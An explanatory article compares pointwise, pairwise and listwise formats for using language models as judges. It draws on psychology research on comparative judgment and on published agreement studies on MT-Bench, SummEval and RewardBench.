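# Pairwise, pointwise and listwise formats for AI judgment

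## What a judge is asked for in each format

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (LLM) to evaluate text written by other models or people. Developers use it mostly for open-ended tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice or explaining an idea, because human graders are slow and expensive. *FairJudge* (2026) names two uses for the verdicts, model evaluation and preference-based alignment. Evaluation uses them to rank models on a benchmark, while alignment uses them as training data to make another model's answers more like the ones the judge preferred.

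In pointwise scoring, also called absolute scoring, the judge scores a single answer on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. In listwise ranking, it receives three or more answers in a single request and puts them in order.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested both pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring, which they called "single answer grading". They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They chose the pointwise format for MT-Bench's headline scores because it was simpler and scaled better. GPT-4 marked each of a model's 160 replies out of 10, and the benchmark score was the average.

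### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks why calendars have leap years, and three models reply:

- X: "The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun. An extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons."
- Y: "A trip round the Sun takes slightly longer than 365 days."
- Z: "The Earth's spin is slowing down, and the extra day makes up for it."

X is right and complete. Y is right but leaves the reader to work out the rest. Z is wrong, since the slowing spin is the reason for leap seconds. The table gives a shortened instruction for each format, with invented but plausible replies.

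| Format | Answers in each prompt | Instruction | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | X; then Y; then Z | Rate this answer from 1 to 10 | 8; 8; 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | X and Y; X and Z; Y and Z | Choose the better answer, or declare a tie | X; X; Y |
| Listwise ranking | X, Y and Z together | Order the answers from best to worst | X, Y, Z |

Real prompts are longer. In both of their formats, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before its verdict. The pairwise judge had to end with A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that a script could find it, and the pointwise judge had to end with a rating. For lists, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, showed GPT-4o seven answers and had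 it return their letters in order from best to worst.

In the example, the pointwise judge gives both X and Y an 8 because it never sees them side by side and has only ten scores to choose from. The gap in Y is easy to spot next to X. But only the pointwise replies show that Z is bad, not just the worst of the three. If all three answers had been wrong, the pairwise and listwise judges would still have picked a winner, at least if the prompt gave them no way to refuse.

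Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, a judge model with openly available weights, write the formats as functions. With some simplification, and with the listwise case added, for a prompt x and answers y:

- pointwise: f(x, y) = s, where s is one of 1, 2, …, K
- pairwise: g(x, y₁, y₂) = 1 or 2, or a tie where the prompt allows one
- listwise: h(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = an ordering of 1, …, n

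Researchers are free to choose K, the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues use 5, Zheng and colleagues use 10, and Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) use 7 in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Either kind of judge can also receive a reference answer and a criterion to judge by. In *Prometheus 2*, the pointwise judge also gets a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, but the pairwise judge gets only the criterion because it has no scale to interpret.

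In pairwise comparison, the judge may choose a winner or grade the strength of its preference, for instance by marking one answer as slightly or significantly better. Wang and colleagues also test a variant they call pairwise scoring, in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt and gives each a number. This is a form of comparison, although it resembles pointwise scoring, because the judge can see the second answer while scoring the first, and the second score depends on the first because the model writes from left to right.

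Two scores can be turned into a comparison by subtracting one from the other. Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and makes its chance of winning a logistic function of the difference in strengths. These strengths are only relative, so they cannot show that Z deserved a 2.

### How many calls each format needs

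For n answers to one question, pointwise scoring takes n calls to the judge, and listwise judging takes one. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Format | Calls for n answers | n = 3 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | n | 3 | 20 |
| Pairwise comparison, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 3 | 190 |
| Pairwise comparison, both orders | n(n − 1) | 6 | 380 |
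| Listwise ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in the number of calls between pairwise and pointwise judging hardly matters with three answers but does with twenty, and a benchmark multiplies it by the number of questions. Zheng and colleagues had LLM judges compare all pairs among six models on 80 questions, which takes 1,200 comparisons per turn, or 2,400 if each pair is judged in both orders. Scoring the same answers one by one takes 480 calls.

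The single listwise call saves less computation than the table suggests, because its prompt has to hold all twenty answers. Wang and colleagues put listwise judging in the same class as pointwise scoring for the amount of computation it needs, because the judge reads each answer once in both formats. In the full pairwise design with both orders, the judge reads each answer 38 times.

A judge's pairwise verdicts can be intransitive, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason why the number of comparisons in a pairwise ranking grows with n² and not with n log n. Merge sort can order 20 items with at most 69 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair, but it relies on inferring that X beats Z if X beats Y and Y beats Z, which can be wrong when verdicts are intransitive.

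### Position bias and ties

Judging each pair twice, once in each order, is a precaution against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With the GPT-3.5 answer first, GPT-4 chose it as more detailed and wider in its range of topics. With the order reversed, it chose the Vicuna answer for the same reasons. Neither explanation would have looked wrong to someone who read it alone. Zheng and colleagues' standard pairwise prompt includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but all three judges they tested with it still showed the bias.

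Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared a judge's verdicts on the same two answers shown in both orders. If X is in slot A and Y in slot B, and the two are then swapped, a judge that replies "A" and then "B" has chosen X both times. One that replies "A" twice has chosen whichever answer came first, and one that replies "B" twice has chosen whichever came last. They also repeated identical prompts, because a judge that samples its output at random can change its verdict even when the order stays the same. The rates they and others measured depend heavily on the judge and on how close the two answers are in quality.

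The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues call this the conservative approach and record a tie if the verdict flips. Their alternative, which needs only one judgment per pair, is to assign positions at random. Each verdict is still as biased as before, but the bias averages out over many prompts. A third option is to average the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible replies in the two orders. If the judge gives answer X a 90% chance of winning in first position and 40% in second, the average is 65% for X, where the conservative rule would record only a tie. Tripathi and colleagues also combine these probabilities across the two orders.

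Correcting for position bias in a list takes many calls. Shi and colleagues rotate the answers so that each one occupies every position once, which takes n calls for n answers instead of one. Covering every possible order of 20 answers would take about 2.4 quintillion calls. Pointwise scoring avoids this bias because the prompt contains no competing answer.

The word "tie" covers different events. A judge may declare a tie when the prompt offers that option, which Shi and colleagues did on one benchmark but not on another. In pointwise scoring, a tie is two equal scores, like the pair of 8s above, and may reflect a coarse scale more than equal quality. Under the conservative rule, a tie can also mean that the judge was asked twice and named a different winner each time. In listwise ranking, ties can go unrecorded, as when Wang and colleagues instructed their judge to break them at random.

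How a study counts ties can greatly change its agreement figure, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched human votes 66% of the time when they kept all 1,343 votes and counted verdicts that flipped with answer order as ties. Leaving out the ties raised agreement to 85%, on 859 votes. Two random judges would agree 33% of the time under the first count and 50% under the second. Wang and colleagues instead give a predicted tie half a point.

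### Two meanings of agreement with people

The claim that a judge matches human judgment can be about single answers or whole models. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and human raters prefer the same answer to a prompt. Zheng and colleagues define it as the chance that one randomly chosen judge of each type will agree on a randomly chosen question. A system-level ranking orders whole models by combining verdicts over many prompts, and the judge's ranking is then compared with the human one.

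A judge can do well at the system level and badly at the item level. For example, if people prefer model P's answers on prompts 1 to 6 out of ten and model Q's on the rest, while the judge prefers P's on prompts 5 to 10 and Q's on the first four, both give P a win rate of 60%, but they agree on only two prompts. The reverse can happen when models are close. If people prefer P on 51 prompts out of 100 and Q on the rest, and the judge differs only by switching two prompts from P to Q, item-level agreement is 98% but the judge ranks Q above P.

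Random mistakes tend to cancel when a benchmark adds up hundreds of verdicts, but a consistent bias towards one model's style does not, and it can reorder a leaderboard even if it affects few individual verdicts. Someone choosing which of two models to deploy can tolerate noisy verdicts, while someone training a model on individual verdicts has more reason to worry about each one.

Studies report different measures, which may explain some apparent disagreements. Wang and colleagues got their best pairwise results when the judge had two options, although two benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto, use five levels of preference. They point out that the builders of those benchmarks checked agreement with Chatbot Arena ratings at the level of models, while Wang and colleagues' own test was item by item. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) also uses Chatbot Arena's crowd votes as the ground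 truth for correlating judges with people.

A judge can have higher item-level agreement with people than people have with each other just by siding with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote X, X and Y on a question. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among the humans is one third. A judge that picks X agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds, twice as high. This higher score doesn't necessarily make it a better judge than a person.

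For system-level rankings the standard measure is a rank correlation, a number from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau counts pairs. If people rank four models P, Q, R, S and the judge ranks them P, R, Q, S, there are six pairs of models, and the two rankings agree on every pair except Q and R. With C pairs in agreement, D in disagreement and no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

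Spearman's rho works from the differences d between each model's two ranks. Here Q and R have each moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 2:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

If a judge's ranking of four models matches the human ranking except for one swap of neighbours, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.8, so values of tau and rho are not interchangeable. The same swap lowers tau by about 0.33 among four models but only about 0.01 among twenty. If the judge instead ranked the humans' favourite of the four last and left the others in order, tau would be 0 and rho −0.2.

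Some correlations are between scores for individual answers rather than whole models. Kim and colleagues, for example, compute Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between two evaluators' scores for individual answers, and report accuracy for pairwise verdicts. Comparing a pointwise correlation of 0.6 with a pairwise accuracy of 85% does not show which format is better.

Several kinds of work do bear on that question. Psychologists compared rating with choosing in human subjects long before language models existed. Agreement studies compare a judge's verdicts with human ones, and measurements of the scores show how often different answers receive the same score. In controlled experiments, researchers change the tone of an answer or a line of the instructions and record whether the verdict changes. In consistency tests, they repeat the question or reverse the order of the answers. Leaderboards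 show the result of combining thousands of verdicts into a ranking, and tasks with checkable answers let researchers compare a judge's verdicts with correct answers instead of with human taste.

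## What psychology learned from people who rate and compare

Psychologists studied the choice between scoring and comparing long before language models existed. Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to measure a quality that has no physical unit, such as how good handwriting is, using only people's judgments of which of two samples is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which researchers now fit to the judgments of LLM judges, is closely related to his law.

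### Thurstone's law

Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always choose the same one. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion, and took the most common impression as its place on the scale. The closer two specimens are on the scale, the more their impressions overlap and the more often the worse one wins, so we can estimate the distance between them from how often each one wins.

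Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of each item follow a normal distribution. His law is then:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and x₁₂ is the win rate of item 1 expressed in standard deviations of the normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 1.28 for 90%). The term r is the correlation between the two impressions within a single comparison. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation is a judge in an unusually generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both specimens. The mood raises r but hardly affects which specimen wins. If a fine specimen instead makes its neighbour look worse, r is negative and the distance between them is exaggerated. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex things like handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey.

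The full law has too many unknowns to solve, since r could differ for every pair, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that r is zero and that all items have the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit of measurement:

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂ ≈ 1.4142 x₁₂

The √2 is there because the difference between two independent impressions, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. A 70% win rate gives a distance of √2 × 0.52, or about 0.74.

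Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling and wanted researchers to test its assumption of equal dispersions by experiment. An eccentric essay that readers judge very differently from one day to the next would violate that assumption. He also thought it was safe to pool verdicts from many people only as long as prejudices for or against some feature of the specimens did not split the group.

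He also noted that lopsided win rates are less reliable measures of distance than even ones. Suppose a judge compares a pair 100 times. Changing a single verdict moves the Case V distance by about 0.04 if one item won 55 times, but by almost 0.4 if it won 99 times.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 does the same job with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. If items A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A wins is:

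P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Rearranged, this says that the difference in strength equals the logarithm of the odds:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 70% win rate, the odds are 0.7/0.3 and the gap is ln(2.33) ≈ 0.85. The same win rate gave a gap of 0.74 under Case V, which uses a different unit.

Gaps add up, so the model can predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.69 and A should beat C 84.5% of the time. Case V predicts 85.3%. The two models differ much only when the items are very unequal. For items four such steps apart, the model predicts 96.7% and Case V predicts 98.2%.

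This convenience depends on strong assumptions. Each item must have the same strength against every opponent, so the model treats intransitive verdicts as chance. Verdicts must be independent, and the judges must broadly agree about what makes an item good. The basic form doesn't allow ties, and it can't estimate a strength for an item that wins every comparison, because no finite strength predicts a 100% win rate. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, solved this problem by adding two imaginary essays to their data, one that had beaten everything it met and one that had lost to everything.

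### Why absolute scales are hard for people

People can tell apart many more stimuli than they can label. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described an experiment where listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. The tones ranged from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second, and listeners were told the right answer after each reply. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they began to make mistakes with five or more. Miller took this as a sign of a limited "channel capacity", the most information a person can give about a stimulus through an absolute judgment. Beyond that limit, adding tones produces more errors but no more information.

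Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, pointed out that people are surprisingly bad at absolute identification, given how well they can tell the same stimuli apart. They proposed that people have no lasting internal scale. In their relative judgment model, a listener compares each tone with the one before and uses the feedback on that earlier tone to work out the new tone's number. If the last tone was number 3 and this one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 5.

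Other psychologists have disputed the model. One group found that accuracy improves after a large jump between stimuli, whereas the model seemed to predict the opposite. Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when its parameters are estimated from individual trials, though he conceded that it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reported further experiments as evidence against the model. The alternative explanation is that people compare a stimulus with examples stored in long-term memory. Whichever explanation is right, people are still poor at identifying individual stimuli that they can easily tell apart.

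These experiments suggest that two essays of slightly different quality can easily get the same mark when a marker reads them separately. They don't show that an essay marker can use only five or seven grades. Essays differ along many dimensions, unlike the tones in these tasks, which differ along one, and no one tells a marker the right answer after each essay.

Markers also have to keep their standard steady. Alastair Pollitt, who brought comparative judgment into school assessment, argued that a marker applying a grade description is really comparing the work with other performances they remember or imagine. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes his warning that these imagined performances are likely to differ between judges. They can presumably also change for a single judge, who has more essays to remember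 as the day's marking goes on.

Differences in severity are the easiest of these problems to write down. Suppose marker j gives essay i the mark:

mark = qᵢ + bⱼ + error

where q is the quality of the essay and b is the marker's leniency. If a lenient marker reads one essay and a severe marker reads another, the difference between the two marks contains the difference between the two markers. If one person compares both essays, b appears on both sides and disappears. In Pollitt's words, "the judge's standard cancels out".

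### Comparative judgment in schools

Pollitt first proposed comparative judgment as a replacement for marking in 2004. It required many comparisons, and his adaptive method was meant to reduce the number. The software pairs pieces of work at random in the first round. For the next few rounds it pairs pieces with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that it estimates the strength of each piece and pairs pieces of similar strength, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information.

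The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first piece wins, so an even match gives the most information. According to Kimbell, whose e-scape project at Goldsmiths developed the software with Pollitt, the designers aimed for a gap of 0.67 in log-odds. At that gap, the stronger piece has odds of 2 to 1, and the comparison gives about 90% of the information of an even match. Judges also don't have to compare one near-identical pair after another.

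The early results looked excellent.

| Study | Work judged | Judges | Comparisons | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-scape, reported by Kimbell | 357 design and technology portfolios | 28 | 3,416 | 0.95 |
| Pollitt's writing pilot, reported by Whitehouse and Pollitt | 1,000 pieces by children aged 9 to 11 | 54 | 8,161 | 0.96 |
| Whitehouse and Pollitt | 564 geography essays | 23 | 3,519 | 0.97 |

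Reliability here is the estimated share of the variation in the final scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. In the geography study, the essays' scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81, so the reliability was 1 − 0.81²/4.96² ≈ 0.97. The judges made only 2.2% of the 158,766 possible comparisons, and the median comparison took 133 seconds.

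Whitehouse and Pollitt contrasted their reliability of 0.97 with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar geography question. The two figures are not like for like, because each essay was compared about 12 times, while the 0.59 describes one marker's agreement with another. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k marks, each with reliability r, is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With 12 marks and an r of 0.59, it gives about 0.95. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore come from judging each essay about 12 times.

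The new scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the marks the essays had received in the actual exam. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggested that geography markers may not share a set of criteria, which would weaken any correlation with their marks. But judges can also agree on a ranking that doesn't reflect what the exam was meant to reward.

### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that the adaptive method was producing some of the reliability. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic. They obtained values above 0.8 from random data, which contained no real differences in quality.

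For example, suppose a coin toss decides every comparison among 16 identical essays. If the software always pairs essays with the same number of wins, after four rounds exactly one essay has won all four and one has lost all four. The top essay's last win was over another unbeaten essay, so the model raises the top essay's score a great deal. In later rounds the software matches it with other lucky essays and rarely with the unlucky ones, although a few comparisons between the two groups would show that they are equally good. Early luck therefore spreads out the scores, and the formula counts that spread as real variation.

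*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) discusses similar evidence from real judges. Separate groups of examiners judged the same 150 English essays, one group using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs. The adaptive method had a reported reliability of 0.97 and the random method 0.72, yet the scores from random pairing correlated more strongly with the pupils' results in other English assessments. When examiners compared every possible pair among a subset of the essays, the reliability estimate for the adaptive method fell to 0.84.

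Another check is to have two panels judge the same work and compare their rankings. In two mathematics studies that Kimbell cites, the correlations between panels were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. On essays for the International Baccalaureate, the reported reliability was 0.95 but the correlation between panels was only 0.64.

The software's developers accepted the criticism and changed the algorithm in 2018. They recommended a wider gap between paired pieces, of at least 1.5 in log-odds, and at least 15 rounds at that gap before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley told Kimbell that these settings were sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing gives a secure result with more rounds of judging. The same problem could affect anyone who chooses close matches to reduce calls to an LLM judge and then uses the spread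 of the resulting strengths as proof of precision.

### Comparisons built from marks

Even without the inflated statistic, comparative judgment seemed to work better than ordinary marking. Benton and Gallacher wanted to know whether this was because people judge better when they see two essays together. In an earlier study, 17 examiners had also marked each of the same 150 essays, so the researchers could combine those marks in different ways and see how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' other results.

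In their most informative test, the researchers rebuilt the random-pairing study using marks instead of judges' comparisons. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given those essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then fitted the same kind of statistical model to these "pseudo-comparisons". The table gives Spearman correlations with a school-based English Language task and with the whole English Literature qualification.

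| Scoring method | Judgments per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | English Language | English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
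| Pseudo-comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjustment subtracts the marker's average from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of that marker's marks. It made a single mark perform as well as the adaptive comparisons. The pseudo-comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical" about placing two essays next to each other. They credited the number of judgments and the statistical model instead.

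Real comparisons did have an advantage in speed. A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average and covered two essays, while marking one essay took about 7 minutes, so examiners judged essays four times as fast. But comparison also required more judgments, so random-pair comparisons took roughly as long overall as triple marking, and they predicted the other results about as well as double marking.

These results come from one exam question, and each correlation is based on only 121 to 128 pupils, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance. The 7 minutes is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, while software timed the comparisons. The examiners who made the comparisons had marked this paper before and the 17 markers had not. Any effect of that experience should have favoured comparison, which makes the good results for marking harder to dismiss.

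### Which advantages carry over to a judge model

A single LLM judge applies the same severity to every answer. When GPT-4 scored every reply in MT-Bench, any general harshness lowered all the models' scores together without changing their order, at least as long as no scores reached the end of the scale. In the equation above, b is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The pseudo-comparisons worked for the same reason, since both marks in each pair came from the same examiner. So one of the main arguments for pairwise comparison with human judges gives little reason to prefer it when a single LLM judge ranks answers.

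The same argument applies if different judge models score different answers, or if a provider updates the judge mid-project. Adjusting each judge's scores by its own average may be enough then, as it was for the examiners, provided that each judge has seen a comparable set of answers. Severity also matters when an answer has to reach a fixed standard, but a purely relative verdict can't show whether it does.

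Comparison also cancels only the bias that affects both answers equally. If a judge overrates long answers, the longer answer still has an unfair advantage. Benton and Gallacher checked for this in their human judges and found no sign that comparison favoured long essays more than the chief examiner's marks did. Their result may not apply to language models, whose preferences may have quite different causes.

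An AI judge largely avoids drift within a session if every call starts afresh with the same model and instructions. It applies the same standard to the thousandth answer as to the first, and answers from earlier calls cannot influence it. This removes another reason for preferring comparisons.

The lack of drift complicates the use of Thurstone's law, which can estimate the distance between two answers only if the judge's choice sometimes varies. If an LLM judge always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the same answer wins every repeat, and a 100% win rate corresponds to no finite distance. Random sampling restores some variation. When researchers rank whole models, most of the useful variation comes from the prompts, because a model that is better overall still loses on some of them. The resulting strengths therefore depend on the choice of prompts as well as on the judge.

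The speed of human comparisons also doesn't obviously carry over to language models. Examiners saved time because choosing a winner is simpler than applying a mark scheme, but a model's cost depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. Extra judgments from one model may also add less, because they tend to share the same biases, while the mistakes of seventeen different examiners partly cancel in the average.

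Coarse discrimination is the human weakness that judge models are most likely to share. A pointwise judge has to score an answer without seeing any others, much like a listener who has to assign a number to a single tone, and LLM judges do tend to bunch their scores. The cause may be different, though. If Stewart and colleagues are right, people cope with absolute scales by relying on the previous item, and a judge model in a fresh call has no previous item. It has only its training and whatever the prompt provides, such as a reference answer or a description of each score. If people rely on stored examples instead, the model is in a better position, because it has seen a vast amount of text. In either case, a second answer in the prompt gives the judge something concrete to compare against, which is a better reason to expect pairwise comparison to help than the fact that it cancels out a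 judge's severity.

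## Item-by-item agreement with human preferences

Researchers can test whether seeing a second answer helps a judge by showing it the same answers separately and together, then comparing its verdicts with human labels. The labels usually record which of two answers people preferred, so the researchers first turn the separate scores into a choice.

### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench answers in both formats, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of the same answers. The table shows agreement on first-turn questions.

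| Verdicts compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and humans | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring answers alone, and humans | 60% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and GPT-4 scoring alone | 70% | 97% |

Without ties, the two formats did equally well. The six-point difference in the first column comes mostly from ties, because GPT-4 often gave two answers the same score when the human voter had a preference. GPT-4's scores and comparisons picked the same winner in 97% of the cases where both picked one. Results were similar for votes from Chatbot Arena, with 64% agreement for comparison and 60% for scoring when ties were counted, and 87% and 85% when they were not.

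Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison both had 85% agreement with people, but this probably overstates pointwise scoring's agreement slightly, because the two figures cover different votes. Leaving out ties removed 42% of the votes for scoring but only 36% for comparison, and the additional votes removed for scoring were probably harder cases. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

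### Small judges on summaries and stories

In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) tested judges much smaller than GPT-4, with between 220 million and 13 billion parameters. One of their datasets, SummEval, has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each. In the pointwise format, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 on a quality such as coherence. In the pairwise format, it compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers ranked the summaries by the share of comparisons each won.

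Comparison matched human judgments far better than scoring did. On coherence, the Spearman correlation with human judgments rose from 0.15 with scoring to 0.51 with comparison for the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5, and from 0.10 to 0.41 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The smallest judge's correlation was close to zero in both formats. On podcast summaries, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.03 with scoring and 0.37 with comparison, although both formats ranked the summarisation systems about equally well.

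The test favored pairwise judgment, since each SummEval summary got one score but took part in 30 comparisons. Extra judgments explained much of the apparent advantage of comparative judgment in schools, but they seem to matter less here. FlanT5's individual comparisons agreed with the human order on 68.0% of pairs, and pooling its comparisons among all 16 summaries raised this only to 70.9%.

How the researchers obtained the scores may have mattered more. They sampled each score from the model, but for comparisons they used the probabilities it gave to the two options. They also tried G-Eval, a scoring method that uses more detailed prompts and averages the possible scores, weighted by their probability. With G-Eval, the larger Llama 2 reached 0.53 on coherence, above its 0.41 for comparison, but comparison still did better in most settings.

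Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, offered a reason for the advantage. They split the probability that a judge gives score s to text y into two parts:

p(s | y) ∝ p(y | s) · p(s)

p(s) is how often the judge uses each score, and p(y | s) describes the kind of text it gives that score, which Liu and colleagues interpret as its standard. If judges differed from people only in p(s), their scores could be corrected by multiplying each score's probability by how often people use that score and dividing by how often the judge does. Suppose a judge gives 4s three times as often as people do, but gives 2s equally often. If it gives a story a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2, the correction cuts the 60% to 20% and leaves the 40% unchanged. After rescaling, 2 is the more likely score, at 67%.

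The correction reduced the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a dataset of stories but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. Liu and colleagues concluded that judges and people have different standards. They proposed that the difference is smaller in comparisons, which resemble the human choices between pairs that developers use to train chat models. The experiment supports the conclusion, but it can't support the proposal because it involved no comparisons. It also measured errors in the size of scores, and a judge can get every score wrong and still put the texts in the right order. Their ranking method, which is built on pairwise verdicts, supports the proposal more directly because it substantially outperformed scoring.

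### Four judges on two preference datasets

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2025. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, Kim and colleagues' specialist judge. Each judge scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, chose between two answers, and scored two answers in one prompt (pairwise scoring). The researchers ran both pairwise methods with the answers in each order and averaged the results, so every method took two calls per pair. They ran each method with and without a written explanation before the verdict.

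The answers came from two datasets. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A judge's overall score is its average over the categories. Wang and colleagues kept the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons in which every human voter picked the same winner. With ties counted as half a point, random guessing would score 50%.

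The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the judge's average verdict weighted by probability, not just its most probable one.

| Judge | Method | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scoring alone | 87.4 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 87.1 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| | Pairwise choice | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
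| Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring alone | 72.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 72.1 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| | Pairwise choice | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Scoring alone | 63.8 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 68.1 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| | Pairwise choice | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Scoring alone | 64.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 70.5 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 80.9 |
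| | Pairwise choice | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

GPT-4o did better choosing between answers than scoring them alone, on both datasets and with or without reasoning. Its best results on RewardBench were 90.5% for pairwise choice and 88.0% for scoring. The lead came mainly from the reasoning category, which covers maths and code (93.6% against 88.0%), and from ordinary chat (98.3% against 94.3%), and there was no lead on hard chat. Ties also affected the gap. When Wang and colleagues used only the most probable verdict, which makes tied scores common, the pairwise lead without reasoning grew from 2.5 points to 5.7.

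When the three small judges did not write out their reasoning, pointwise scoring beat pairwise choice in all six comparisons, four times by more than ten points. Pairwise choice did better in all six when they wrote out their reasoning, though by only 0.1 points for Mistral-7B on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues recommend pointwise scoring for small judges because the judges' best pointwise results, all achieved without reasoning, were higher than their best pairwise results. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, reached 81.6% on MT-Bench with pointwise scoring and no reasoning, compared with 75.4% with pairwise choice and reasoning.

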